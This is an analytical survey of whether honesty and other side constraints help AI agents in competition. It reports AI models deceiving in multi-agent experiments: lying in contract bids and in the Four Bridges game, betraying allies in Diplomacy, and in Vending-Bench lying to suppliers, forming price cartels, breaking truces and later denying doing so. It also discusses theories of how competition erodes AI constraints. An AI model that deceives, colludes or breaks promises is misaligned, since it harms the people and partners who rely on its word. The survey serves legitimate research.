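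Deceptive strategies worked better on unfamiliar contracts. When agents applied a strategy developed on one contract to nine others, Gemini and Qwen each won all nine with deceptive strategies. Qwen won six (67%) with an honesty-guided strategy, a difference of only three wins. Unlike an honest pitch, a false claim of long experience can help with any client because it doesn't depend on what the bidder can really do.

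*Evolving Deception* calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a rare alternative could not displace. A single revision can't establish that, especially since the client never finds out whether the winner can deliver. Suppose an honest bidder wins one bid in ten. A liar wins more often, but after each contract it has a 50% chance of being exposed by the client and never hired again. The liar will win two contracts on average, and the honest bidder will overtake it after 20 bids. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their contests may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

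### Whether others believe honest warnings

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent tells the truth to others who have no particular reason to believe it. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which gives 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents who share it, and nothing to three or more. An agent who chooses the fourth room, the "death room", loses 1 point. One agent knows which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

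If everyone avoids the death room, at least two agents have to share a room. The best possible total is then 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, or 1.5 each on average. If one agent goes into the death room and the others spread out, the total is only 5, but the informed agent gets 2. So when the informed agent warns the others and they act on it, the group gains a point and the informed agent loses half a point on average.

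Eight leading models played the informed role in 392 games and behaved deceptively in 73% of them, under a broad definition of deception that includes keeping silent. Individual rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The informed agent lost little by being honest, since it had a food room to itself in 91% of games and this share varied little with how it behaved.

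The main reason was that warnings did little to keep other agents out of the death room. Even when the informed agent named the room outright, someone entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of other games. About half of the agents that received an honest warning openly questioned it, and 44% of these entered the room, compared with 21% of those that raised no doubts.

In a second version, every agent knew that one of them had the information, but not which one. The uninformed agents now took honest warnings seriously, and someone entered the death room in only one of 229 games with an honest informant. Deception also fell steeply in six of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 90% to 0%. Grok 4.6 mostly kept deceiving, and often denied knowing anything. An agent's honesty may therefore have little effect unless others know it has information to share.

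Casey and colleagues also compared the same model with and without something close to a constraint. They used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 as the other agents. One intervention, steering, shifted the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. The other trained the model to answer honestly under adversarial pressure.

| Version of the informed agent | Deceptive games | Food room to itself | Someone entered the death room |
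|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86% | 80% | 92% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% | 22% |

Honesty was a big disadvantage here, because the Gemma agents were more willing to believe warnings. They also responded faster than the informed agent, so they could take the food rooms before it reached one. Casey and colleagues found no evidence that the interventions made the model play worse, though they could not rule it out. Their comparison measures the disadvantage of a hidden constraint, since the other agents did not know they were dealing with an unusually honest model and had no later round in which to reward its honesty.

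### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate openly and then submit secret orders, so an ally can attack without warning. A player usually needs another's support to defeat an equal opponent. The media company Every had AI models play dozens of games, and its article *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) concludes that the best performers learned to lie and betray. Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, which includes a launch note from the makers, says OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when losing.

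Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* describes o3 keeping up false alliances in Diplomacy for more than 40 turns. Players deal with each other repeatedly and can change sides, which would seem to favour a trustworthy ally, but o3's victims evidently noticed the deception too late to do much about it. Rivals could also exploit Claude's loyalty without returning it. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Claude cooperated with everyone, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizer would have dropped an ally it expected to betray it. The two models also differ in much besides honesty, and o3 may simply have been the better strategist.

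### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests models by having them run a simulated vending business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages the business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. AI Engineer describes price wars, trade and collaboration between them, though each model is scored separately. According to *Andon Labs*, a page about Anthropic's outside testers, the prompt for one model included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

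Deceit sometimes brought an immediate profit. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought only from him, when it had been ordering from his competitors. The model also organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism adds that the model steered rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation.

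But the more deceptive model did not always win. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception, even though Opus 4.7 lied. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* gives a similar account, but its source is Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive behaviour of earlier Claude models, and fewer price cartels, but Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors. Its honesty may not be the reason, because a model that loses money to dishonest suppliers will earn less even if it lies as freely as its competitors. A post collected by Backlist cites Anthropic's own documentation, which lists weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's failings. According to Spokes Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model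 falls for scams about 30 times as often as Opus 4.7, though that figure is third-hand.

Its successor, Claude Fable 5, also lied, inventing a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It was the only model to propose price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Yet Distill Intelligence's summary says it underperformed.

The most detailed figures come from a contest in July 2026. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports the final balances, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports how many truces each model broke across all runs.

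| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

The winner broke few truces, but so did the model that came last. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Sol broke a deal over drinks, which cost each model $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers split 300 customers at $2.15, each earns $65. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, the seller charging $2.14 earns $192.

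An agent with a rule against price-fixing would have refused to join this cartel. If its rivals had fixed prices without it, it could have charged $2.14 and earned the same $192 without breaking a promise. The constraint would have reduced its profit only if its rivals would not have raised their prices without its false promise.

In the July contest, the models knew their competitors were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. A model could recognise a rival that had cheated earlier in the year, but couldn't identify it as Opus 5, for example, and look up that model's record. Accounts of the vending contests and the Diplomacy games describe the lies in much more detail than the victims' responses, so they provide little evidence on whether partners later punished deceit.

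### Agents that refuse

Other experiments test a rule against giving in. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one agent holds $100 and is told to keep as much as it can, while another asks it to donate to a cause. Fifteen agents played both roles across 1,049 games. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained only 2%. Agents that refused the first request generally lost the least.

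Sadab and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate two models that never lost as holders, and the share of the money it gave away fell from 95% to 1%. This properly compares one model with and without a rule, but in this game the holder loses nothing by refusing. The asker can't threaten anything and has nothing to sell, so an agent that always says no gets a perfect score. An agent facing an extortioner would have to weigh the harm the extortioner might do if refused, and an agent that refused a trading partner might lose the deal.

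Cooperative agents can't refuse everybody, so they have to work out whom to trust. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) placed 150 navigators in a simplified New York with 100 agents that tried to divert them past advertising billboards. Over ten rounds of training, the share of navigators that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, and the navigators became more willing to take good advice from each other. But even in the safest round, 70.7% of them ended up at a billboard at some point.

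This happened although the navigators immediately rejected more than 90% of the bad advice they got. Small risks add up over a long journey. An agent that rejects bad advice 95% of the time has a 64% chance of following it at least once in 20 encounters. So an agent that could lose everything in one bad encounter would need a much lower chance of being fooled each time than Gauthier's formula suggests.

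### Nonviolent campaigns

The best-known evidence on how restrained people fare against unrestrained opponents comes from political movements. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The governments they faced were often willing to use force, yet mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

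Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation for the success of nonviolent campaigns resembles the commitment argument. Nonviolent campaigns attracted about 200,000 participants on average, four times as many as violent ones, because people who would never join a guerrilla army will join a march or a strike. Soldiers and officials can also change sides more easily if they don't expect the movement to kill them. These gains depend on people being able to see that the movement is peaceful and being free to withdraw support from the government.

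Nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones in the 2010s, but most of them failed. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 9% of violent ones. Chenoweth suggested that nonviolent campaigns failed partly because turnouts were smaller, they relied too much on street protests, and governments had learned how to divide them.

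Movements also choose their methods, so a difference in success rates may reflect the situations they were in. Suppose the method makes no difference, and any campaign succeeds 60% of the time against a weak government and 20% against a strong one. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns faced weak governments and 80% of violent ones faced strong governments, the success rates would be 52% and 28%, which is almost the gap that Chenoweth and Stephan found. They adjusted for factors such as the type of regime and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but organisers know things about their prospects that no dataset records. A movement may also take up arms because peaceful protest has failed, in which case a hard case is counted as a violent campaign.

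Many participants chose nonviolence as a tactic and would have dropped it if it had stopped working. So the record is better evidence about visible restraint than about side constraints.

### Conditions under which deceit paid

The studies differ in whether the same parties met again, whether others could learn how an agent had behaved, and whether a dissatisfied partner could go elsewhere.

| Setting | Repeated? | Did reputations carry over? | Could partners leave? | Result |
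|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over goods | No | No | Could refuse, but had no other partner | Profit training raised both gains and dishonesty |
| Bidding for contracts | Only so that bidders could learn | No | Client could pick the rival | More deceptive bids won more often after revision |
| Four Bridges | No | No | No | Honesty was cheap when others ignored warnings, expensive when they heeded them |
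| Diplomacy | Yes | Within a game | Yes | A habitual liar beat a loyal ally |
| Vending Arena | Yes | Within a run, under a pseudonym | Yes | No consistent pattern |
| Political campaigns | Over months or years | Yes | Yes, at some risk | Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often |

Restraint did best in the political campaigns, where the public could see how a movement behaved and abandon the other side. Dishonesty seems to help most in one-off settings, where in theory a liar has the least to fear. The game Diplomacy doesn't fit this pattern. Its players could desert a liar but still lost to one, perhaps because they were slow to detect the lies. The pattern is only suggestive, because the settings are few and differ in many other ways.

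### What an adequate test would need

A proper test would run the same model with and without a constraint, and vary whether the other agents know about it. Using the standing payoffs, the average scores might look like this invented example:

| | Others don't know | Others know |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the constraint** | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| **With the constraint** | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The left column shows that the constraint lowers the model's score by 0.4 when other agents don't respond to it. The right column includes their responses, and there the constrained model scores 1.4 higher than the unconstrained one. If it had scored lower there too, the commitment argument would have failed in that setting. The comparison should also include unconstrained models that falsely claim to be constrained. If they scored 3.3, an agent would do better to pretend to be constrained for as long as the pretence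 worked.

The other agents would need evidence of the constraint that a model only pretending to be constrained could not supply, such as a verified record of how the model was trained or the chance to test it themselves. Researchers would also have to check that the constraint holds in the game they are using, since how often a model breaks promises can differ greatly between games. To check that the intervention hasn't simply made the model less capable, they could compare the two versions on tasks where lying doesn't help.

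Detecting a difference also takes many runs. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a researcher needs about 400 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4. Five or six simulated years of vending machines are far too few to detect a difference that small relative to the variation in scores.

Four Bridges already provides most of the data for the left column, with 49 games for each version. To fill in the right column, its designers could show the uninformed agents which players had received honesty training. They could also have the same agents play several rounds and choose their own partners, so that an agent that gave up a food room by telling the truth could benefit from its honesty later.

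## Whether constrained agents survive long competition

The experiments so far measure how well agents do over a few encounters or a simulated year. Over longer periods, success also affects which kinds of agents become common. Firms expand or close, people copy whoever seems to be doing well, and AI companies build on some models and retire others. A constraint might therefore die out even if agents without it do only slightly better each time.

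Survival in long competition also depends on how well an agent does relative to her rivals. If a constraint raises its holder's payoff by 1 and her rivals' payoffs by 2, she is better off with it, but agents like her will become rarer.

### The argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour AI systems with weak moral limits. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents open-ended goals along with side constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it does better whenever a crime would be useful and unlikely to be caught. Other companies then copy that agent or lose business to it.

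Hendrycks's reason, that agents with weaker constraints have more options, is the subset proof repeated over many generations.

He takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Agents must vary, later agents must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, since developers who reuse a successful model's code and training data produce enough resemblance, and so do agents that imitate each other.

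Hendrycks also stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. If 1% of agents lack a certain constraint, and their numbers grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else's, they will make up half the population after about 460 generations. That would take humans more than 11,000 years, but only about nine years for agents that companies replaced every week.

If the constraint instead brings the 1% advantage, constrained agents will grow from 1% to half of the population just as quickly. Long competition magnifies a small advantage, but someone still has to show which side has it. Hendrycks's example assumes that customers and partners treat both agents alike, which is plausible if the crimes stay secret but less so if people know which company uses the looser rule.

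He considers several forces that make animals and people cooperate, and doubts that they would protect humans from AI. Agents return favours only while they can gain from the other side, and AIs may eventually have nothing to gain from humans. Kin selection favours relatives, and humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups that include humans would lose to groups made up only of AIs once the humans added nothing. He also does not want to rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality, because that would help only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them.

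Most of these objections concern how AIs would treat humans. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may find it useful to cooperate with one another. A promise-keeping AI could therefore survive in his scenario if it dealt mainly with agents able to reward it.

### Copying the winning strategy

Good agents may not have to lose, because they can copy whatever works. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy this AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

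Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano says we might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to things humans like. His argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, is that if the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI.

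The argument works best for agents that differ only in their final goals. Someone who wants to build hospitals can earn money the same way as someone who wants to make paperclips. But a side constraint limits how an agent will pursue its goals. If lying is the best way to gain influence, an honest agent can't copy that strategy, even to stop a liar from taking over.

The assumption can fail in other ways too. The winning strategy may cause suffering that a good agent wants to prevent. A good agent may have frail people to protect while its rival has nobody. It may also use more resources ensuring that its copies and successors share its values. A reckless agent can act while a careful one is still working out whether the plan is wrong.

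Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and each earn 10% a year on what they own. One values growth for its own sake and reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on people it cares about, so it grows by 9% a year. After a century, the first has about two and a half times as much as the second. The second could have kept up by reinvesting everything and spending on those people later, but that works only if the competition eventually ends and the people can wait.

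This problem is harder to solve by agreement than an arms race might be. Two ordinary rivals have a reason to slow down because both waste resources by racing, but an agent that enjoys expanding has no such reason. Someone would have to be powerful enough to stop it, and might then abuse that power.

Human error is a further difficulty. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai argues that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes would have the same weakness. Christiano adds that people might hand their resources to an AI with different goals because doing so seemed wise at the time.

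The symmetry can also fail in the constrained agent's favour, because an unconstrained agent may be unable to copy a strategy that depends on being trusted. We can't infer from the strategy-stealing assumption whether such strategies are worth more than the ones a constraint rules out.

### Can competition produce moral agents?

Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that competition created human kindness. People who fight alone lose to groups, so friendship and loyalty spread. Anger at cheats also helped, because it led people to punish them. Millidge thinks many competing AIs might develop similar habits.

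He also doubts that fierce competition leaves only one kind of winner. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet they remain diverse. As one species becomes common, others do better by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. By the same reasoning, if cheats became common among AI agents, being good at detecting them would become more worthwhile.

For cooperative values to evolve, according to Millidge, agents need roughly equal power, gains from working together, ways to communicate, and memory of how others behaved. The standing payoffs show why memory matters. Suppose that after each deal two partners have a chance *d* of dealing again, and that neither will ever cooperate again after a betrayal. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to each, while betraying now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperation is better when *d* is above one half.

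AI agents might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember an offence for decades and perhaps inspect each other's internal workings. But one agent might become so powerful that it no longer needs partners, and agents with a single fixed goal may have less to trade than people, who want many different things.

An entirely selfish agent would also cooperate when *d* is above one half, so memory and repeated dealings can explain cooperation without any constraint. Millidge separately explains moral rules as a response to people's limited ability to calculate. People can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, so they follow a general rule against stealing, much as the forager was better off never eating white mushrooms. Sufficiently capable AIs might not need such rules, because they could calculate each time whether to betray, though Millidge allows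 that they might always find it better not to.

Commenters on the published talk were less hopeful. One predicted that agents who treat their friends well because it is useful, rather than caring about them for their own sake, would turn on their allies as soon as the situation changed. Another thought that people's willingness to cooperate against their immediate interests makes them exploitable, and would work badly once selfish, fast-copying competitors arrived. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs might not include humans.

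Human history shows that competition doesn't always eliminate people who refuse to betray their friends. But people evolved among others about as strong and clever as themselves, so this is limited evidence about a population of AIs.

### An AI that can only cooperate

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how a constraint might destroy the conditions that make it useful. In its model, people meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person first chooses between a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and one that is free to betray. Each player can see which AI the other has chosen, but not what kind of person the other is.

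Selfish people care only about the payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the standing payoffs and a bonus of 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator. She prefers that to the 5 she would get by betraying a cooperator.

Without the bound AI, she has to guess what her partner will do. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 6*p* if she cooperates and 1 + 4*p* if she betrays him, so she cooperates only if *p* is at least one half. When conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone betrays everyone and gets 1.

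The bound AI lets some of them escape from this. A conditional cooperator with a free AI will cooperate with someone who visibly can't betray her, though she still defends herself against other free AIs. So when the first person adopts a bound AI, conditional cooperators begin to cooperate with her, and each such meeting becomes worth 6 to her instead of 1. Selfish people exploit her, and those meetings become worth 0 instead of 1. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population, she gains by adopting when

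5*x* > 1 − *x*,

which is true when *x* is above one sixth. Between one sixth and one half, the bound AI makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise have failed.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the bound AI, though. Adopting it gains cooperation only from those who still use free AIs, because users of bound AIs cooperate with everybody anyway. As more people adopt it, the rest have less reason to follow. If *x* is 0.3, adoption stops when about 53% of conditional cooperators, or 16% of the whole population, use the bound AI.

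A bound user gets 3 from every conditional cooperator she meets and 0 from everyone else, for an average of 0.9. A conditional cooperator with a free AI gets 3 from bound users and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.32. These two groups together average about 1.10. A selfish person gets 5 from each bound user and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.64.

These averages leave out the bonus, because Ao and Wu assume that material success determines which preferences spread. With the bonus included, both AIs are worth 1.8 to a conditional cooperator, which is why she is willing to use the bound one even though it earns her less. As selfish people prosper, the share of conditional cooperators falls, and fewer of them adopt the bound AI:

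| Share of conditional cooperators | Share of them using the bound AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, the bound AI makes both them and selfish people richer than they would be without it, but selfish people gain more. When conditional cooperators fall to 20%, they are slightly poorer than they would be without the AI. At one sixth, nobody uses it any more, so everyone betrays everyone, both kinds earn 1, and selection stops. Without the bound AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 30%, because everyone would have behaved alike and earned the same, whatever their preferences.

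Ao and Wu reach a conclusion similar to Hendrycks's, but they point out that their reasoning is almost the reverse. Hendrycks argues that constrained agents lose because they have fewer options. Ao and Wu argue that the constraint works well enough for people to want it, and that selfish people then take most of the gains.

Whether the bound AI makes its user more capable depends on her goals. If she wants mutual cooperation for its own sake, the first person to adopt the AI gains whenever *x* is above one sixth. If she wants only money, she earns 3*x*, which exceeds 1 only when *x* is above one third.

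The model also assumes that people's preferences change only through differences in material success, and that each game is a single encounter. Human preferences may take generations to shift in this way, whereas companies replace AI systems much sooner. By the time the share of conditional cooperators had fallen much, people might be choosing between quite different AIs.

### Poor visibility, leaks and refusals

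In the first of Ao and Wu's three changes to the model, each person sees the other's AI only some of the time. If the chance of seeing it, *v*, is above one third, the share at which adoption ends rises from 1/6 to 1/(6*v*). That share is about 21% when *v* is 0.8 and 33% when *v* is 0.5. People give up a bound AI sooner because, when nobody notices it, it exposes its user to betrayal without leading anyone to cooperate.

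This protects the conditional cooperators as a group, because selection against them stops when the population stops adopting the bound AI. If *v* is 0.5, a population with 30% conditional cooperators never adopts the bound AI and stays at 30%, but the conditional cooperators also never cooperate.

Ao and Wu next consider a bound AI that fails one time in ten, leaving its user free to choose. Everyone knows the failure rate, but only the user knows when a failure happens. The cutoff falls slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%. Conditional cooperators still find it worthwhile to cooperate with the user, who can occasionally protect herself from a selfish opponent or betray a trusting one. Like the dealer who bound himself to be honest only two times in five, she gets most of the trust and some of the profits of cheating. Because these failures make the bound AI more attractive, people keep using it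 for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further. Ao and Wu prove this only for low failure rates, which with these payoffs means below one in three. An AI that failed more often might attract selfish people too.

The third change lets people refuse a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. If either refuses, both get a fixed amount below 3, say 0.5. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the bound AI and refuses to deal with free ones. Even selfish people use it, because anyone who switched to a free AI would be refused and get 0.5 instead of 3. Selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn 3, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators.

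Other equilibria are less favourable. The original pattern of exploitation can persist whenever conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population. If a refusal yields 0.5, there is also an equilibrium when their share is between one twelfth and one sixth, in which every conditional cooperator uses a bound AI and refuses all free ones. At a share of 10%, they refuse nine out of ten partners and average 0.75, while selfish people average 0.95. Refusing prevents exploitation, but it yields less than the 1 each that two free agents get by betraying each other.

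Selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators in these equilibria, because they can always make the same choices and then betray whenever their AI allows it. At best, then, a right to refuse lets conditional cooperators earn as much as selfish people, and whether it does depends on which equilibrium people settle into.

### An AI that cooperates only with its own kind

The bound AI in this model has to cooperate even with an opponent that will probably betray it. Most rules against betrayal don't demand this. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, for example, betrays known cheats. This is a reason to replace the bound AI with one that cooperates with its own kind and defects against all others.

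Suppose a share *k* of the population uses this reciprocal AI, and people can see who does. A user gets 3 from each other user and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2*k*. As long as conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, people with free AIs get 1 from everybody, because reciprocal AIs defect against them and they defect against each other. So the first person to adopt the reciprocal AI loses nothing, and each later adopter gains.

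With conditional cooperators at 30%, the results are very different from Ao and Wu's:

| AI available besides the free one | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One that always cooperates | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| Reciprocal AI, used only by conditional cooperators | 1.60 | 1 |
| Reciprocal AI, used by everyone | 3 | 3 |

Selfish people have a good reason to switch to the reciprocal AI. It prevents them from betraying its other users, but those users would not have trusted an unconstrained AI anyway. Once everyone has switched, the two kinds of people do equally well. Ao and Wu's result therefore depends on a constraint that leaves users unable to refuse to deal with cheats or defend themselves.

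Reciprocal AIs are safe only if others can't imitate them too well. Suppose they always recognise each other, but a free AI passes for one with probability *f*. When it does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Reciprocal AIs earn more than free ones when their share of the population, *k*, is above *f*/(2 − 3*f*). This is Gauthier's threshold for agents that never fail to recognise their own kind. If *f* is 0.1, reciprocal AIs spread once they make up more than about 6% of the population. If *f* is 0.4, they need more than half, and if *f* is 0.5 or higher, they always lose.

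How a reciprocal AI defines "its own kind" also matters. If two companies each sell a reciprocal AI that recognises only its own brand, and each has half the population, users average 2 instead of 3. Each AI would do better to test how the other behaves, as the simulating programs do. People who deal in person are also at risk, because a reciprocal AI that recognised only other machines would favour machines over humans, as Hendrycks expects AIs to do.

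### Hidden motives and like meeting like

People's motives are usually harder to see than the choice of AI in these models. Ao and Wu cite a 2007 paper by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya for the common finding that, when people meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, selection weakly favours those who maximize their own material payoff. This makes sense because partners who can't tell two agents apart have to treat them alike. The distortions that Heifetz and colleagues describe are profitable only if others can at least partly see them.

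Visible signs of a good character may not help for long either. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that a successful signal attracts mimics until it loses its meaning, and that this may repeat endlessly with new signals and new mimics. The bound AI avoids this problem because a selfish person can use it as a signal only by giving up the option to betray.

Moral preferences can also survive if people with similar preferences tend to meet. Suppose each person meets someone of her own kind with probability *s*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Some people always cooperate and the rest always betray. If cooperators are a share *r* of the population, they earn more when

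3*s* > 1 + (1 − *s*)*r*.

A few cooperators can therefore spread among cheats if *s* is above one third. Once nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators can resist a few cheats only if *s* is above one half.

Alger and Weibull (2013) study this kind of sorting with an agent they call *homo moralis*. She gives some weight to her own payoff and the rest to a moral part, the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. They find that selection favours a moral weight equal to the degree of sorting. With the standing payoffs, she always cooperates if that weight is above one half and never cooperates if it is below one third, the same two thresholds as before.

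Like Frank's guilt, this concern for morality isn't a side constraint, because a large enough payoff outweighs it. With a weight of 0.6 on morality, *homo moralis* won't betray a cooperator for a payoff of 5, but she will for 9. Alger and Weibull's result helps explain how a concern for morality could survive competition, but not why anyone would refuse to betray a partner whatever the payoff.

Sorting also makes Millidge's claim about groups more precise, because group competition favours cooperators only when the groups differ enough in their share of cooperators. Suppose two equally large groups have members who deal only with their own group, and cooperators and cheats multiply in proportion to their payoffs. If one group is 90% cooperators and the other 10%, cooperators rise from 50% to 59% of the combined population in a generation, even though cheats do better inside each group. If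 the groups are 80% and 20% cooperators, the cooperators' overall share falls to 47%.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can impose a limit on itself and later remove it because of its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this commitment in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

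Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Firstpost reports a second reason, that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of managing risk.

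Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes worked because he couldn't untie them himself. Anthropic could change its own policy, and its chief executive and board unanimously approved the new version.

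The company reasoned about the pledge as a means of reducing the total risk from AI, and it concluded that pausing alone might increase that risk. A company under a strict side constraint against building AI without adequate safeguards would have stopped regardless of what its rivals did.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. It also includes commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the change from an AI that always cooperates to one that cooperates only with its own kind. The company is less exposed to careless rivals, but it has to find out what they are doing, and if each developer waits for the others, none will pause.

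One objection to the change is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. A developer without serious rivals loses little by waiting, so a promise that lapses under competition protects the public mainly when it least needs protection. Anyone relying on the new commitments also has to consider that Anthropic may revise them again. In its defence, the company announced the change openly, before the situation it feared had arisen, which is better than keeping a pledge it expected to break.

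Anthropic's removal of its pledge fits Hendrycks's prediction that rivalry wears down safety limits, but it isn't an example of a constrained company failing. Anthropic kept the pledge for more than two years and removed it because of what it expected to happen. The episode doesn't show how much a pause would have hurt the company, or whether the pledge had attracted customers and staff who valued it.

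The limit may also have influenced others. GovAI says safety frameworks of this kind were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A legal duty to pause would remove much of the disadvantage Anthropic feared, because its competitors would have to pause too. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge whether each leading developer's safety case is good enough, and that countries coordinate their rules so that developers in the most lenient country don't set the pace for everyone else.
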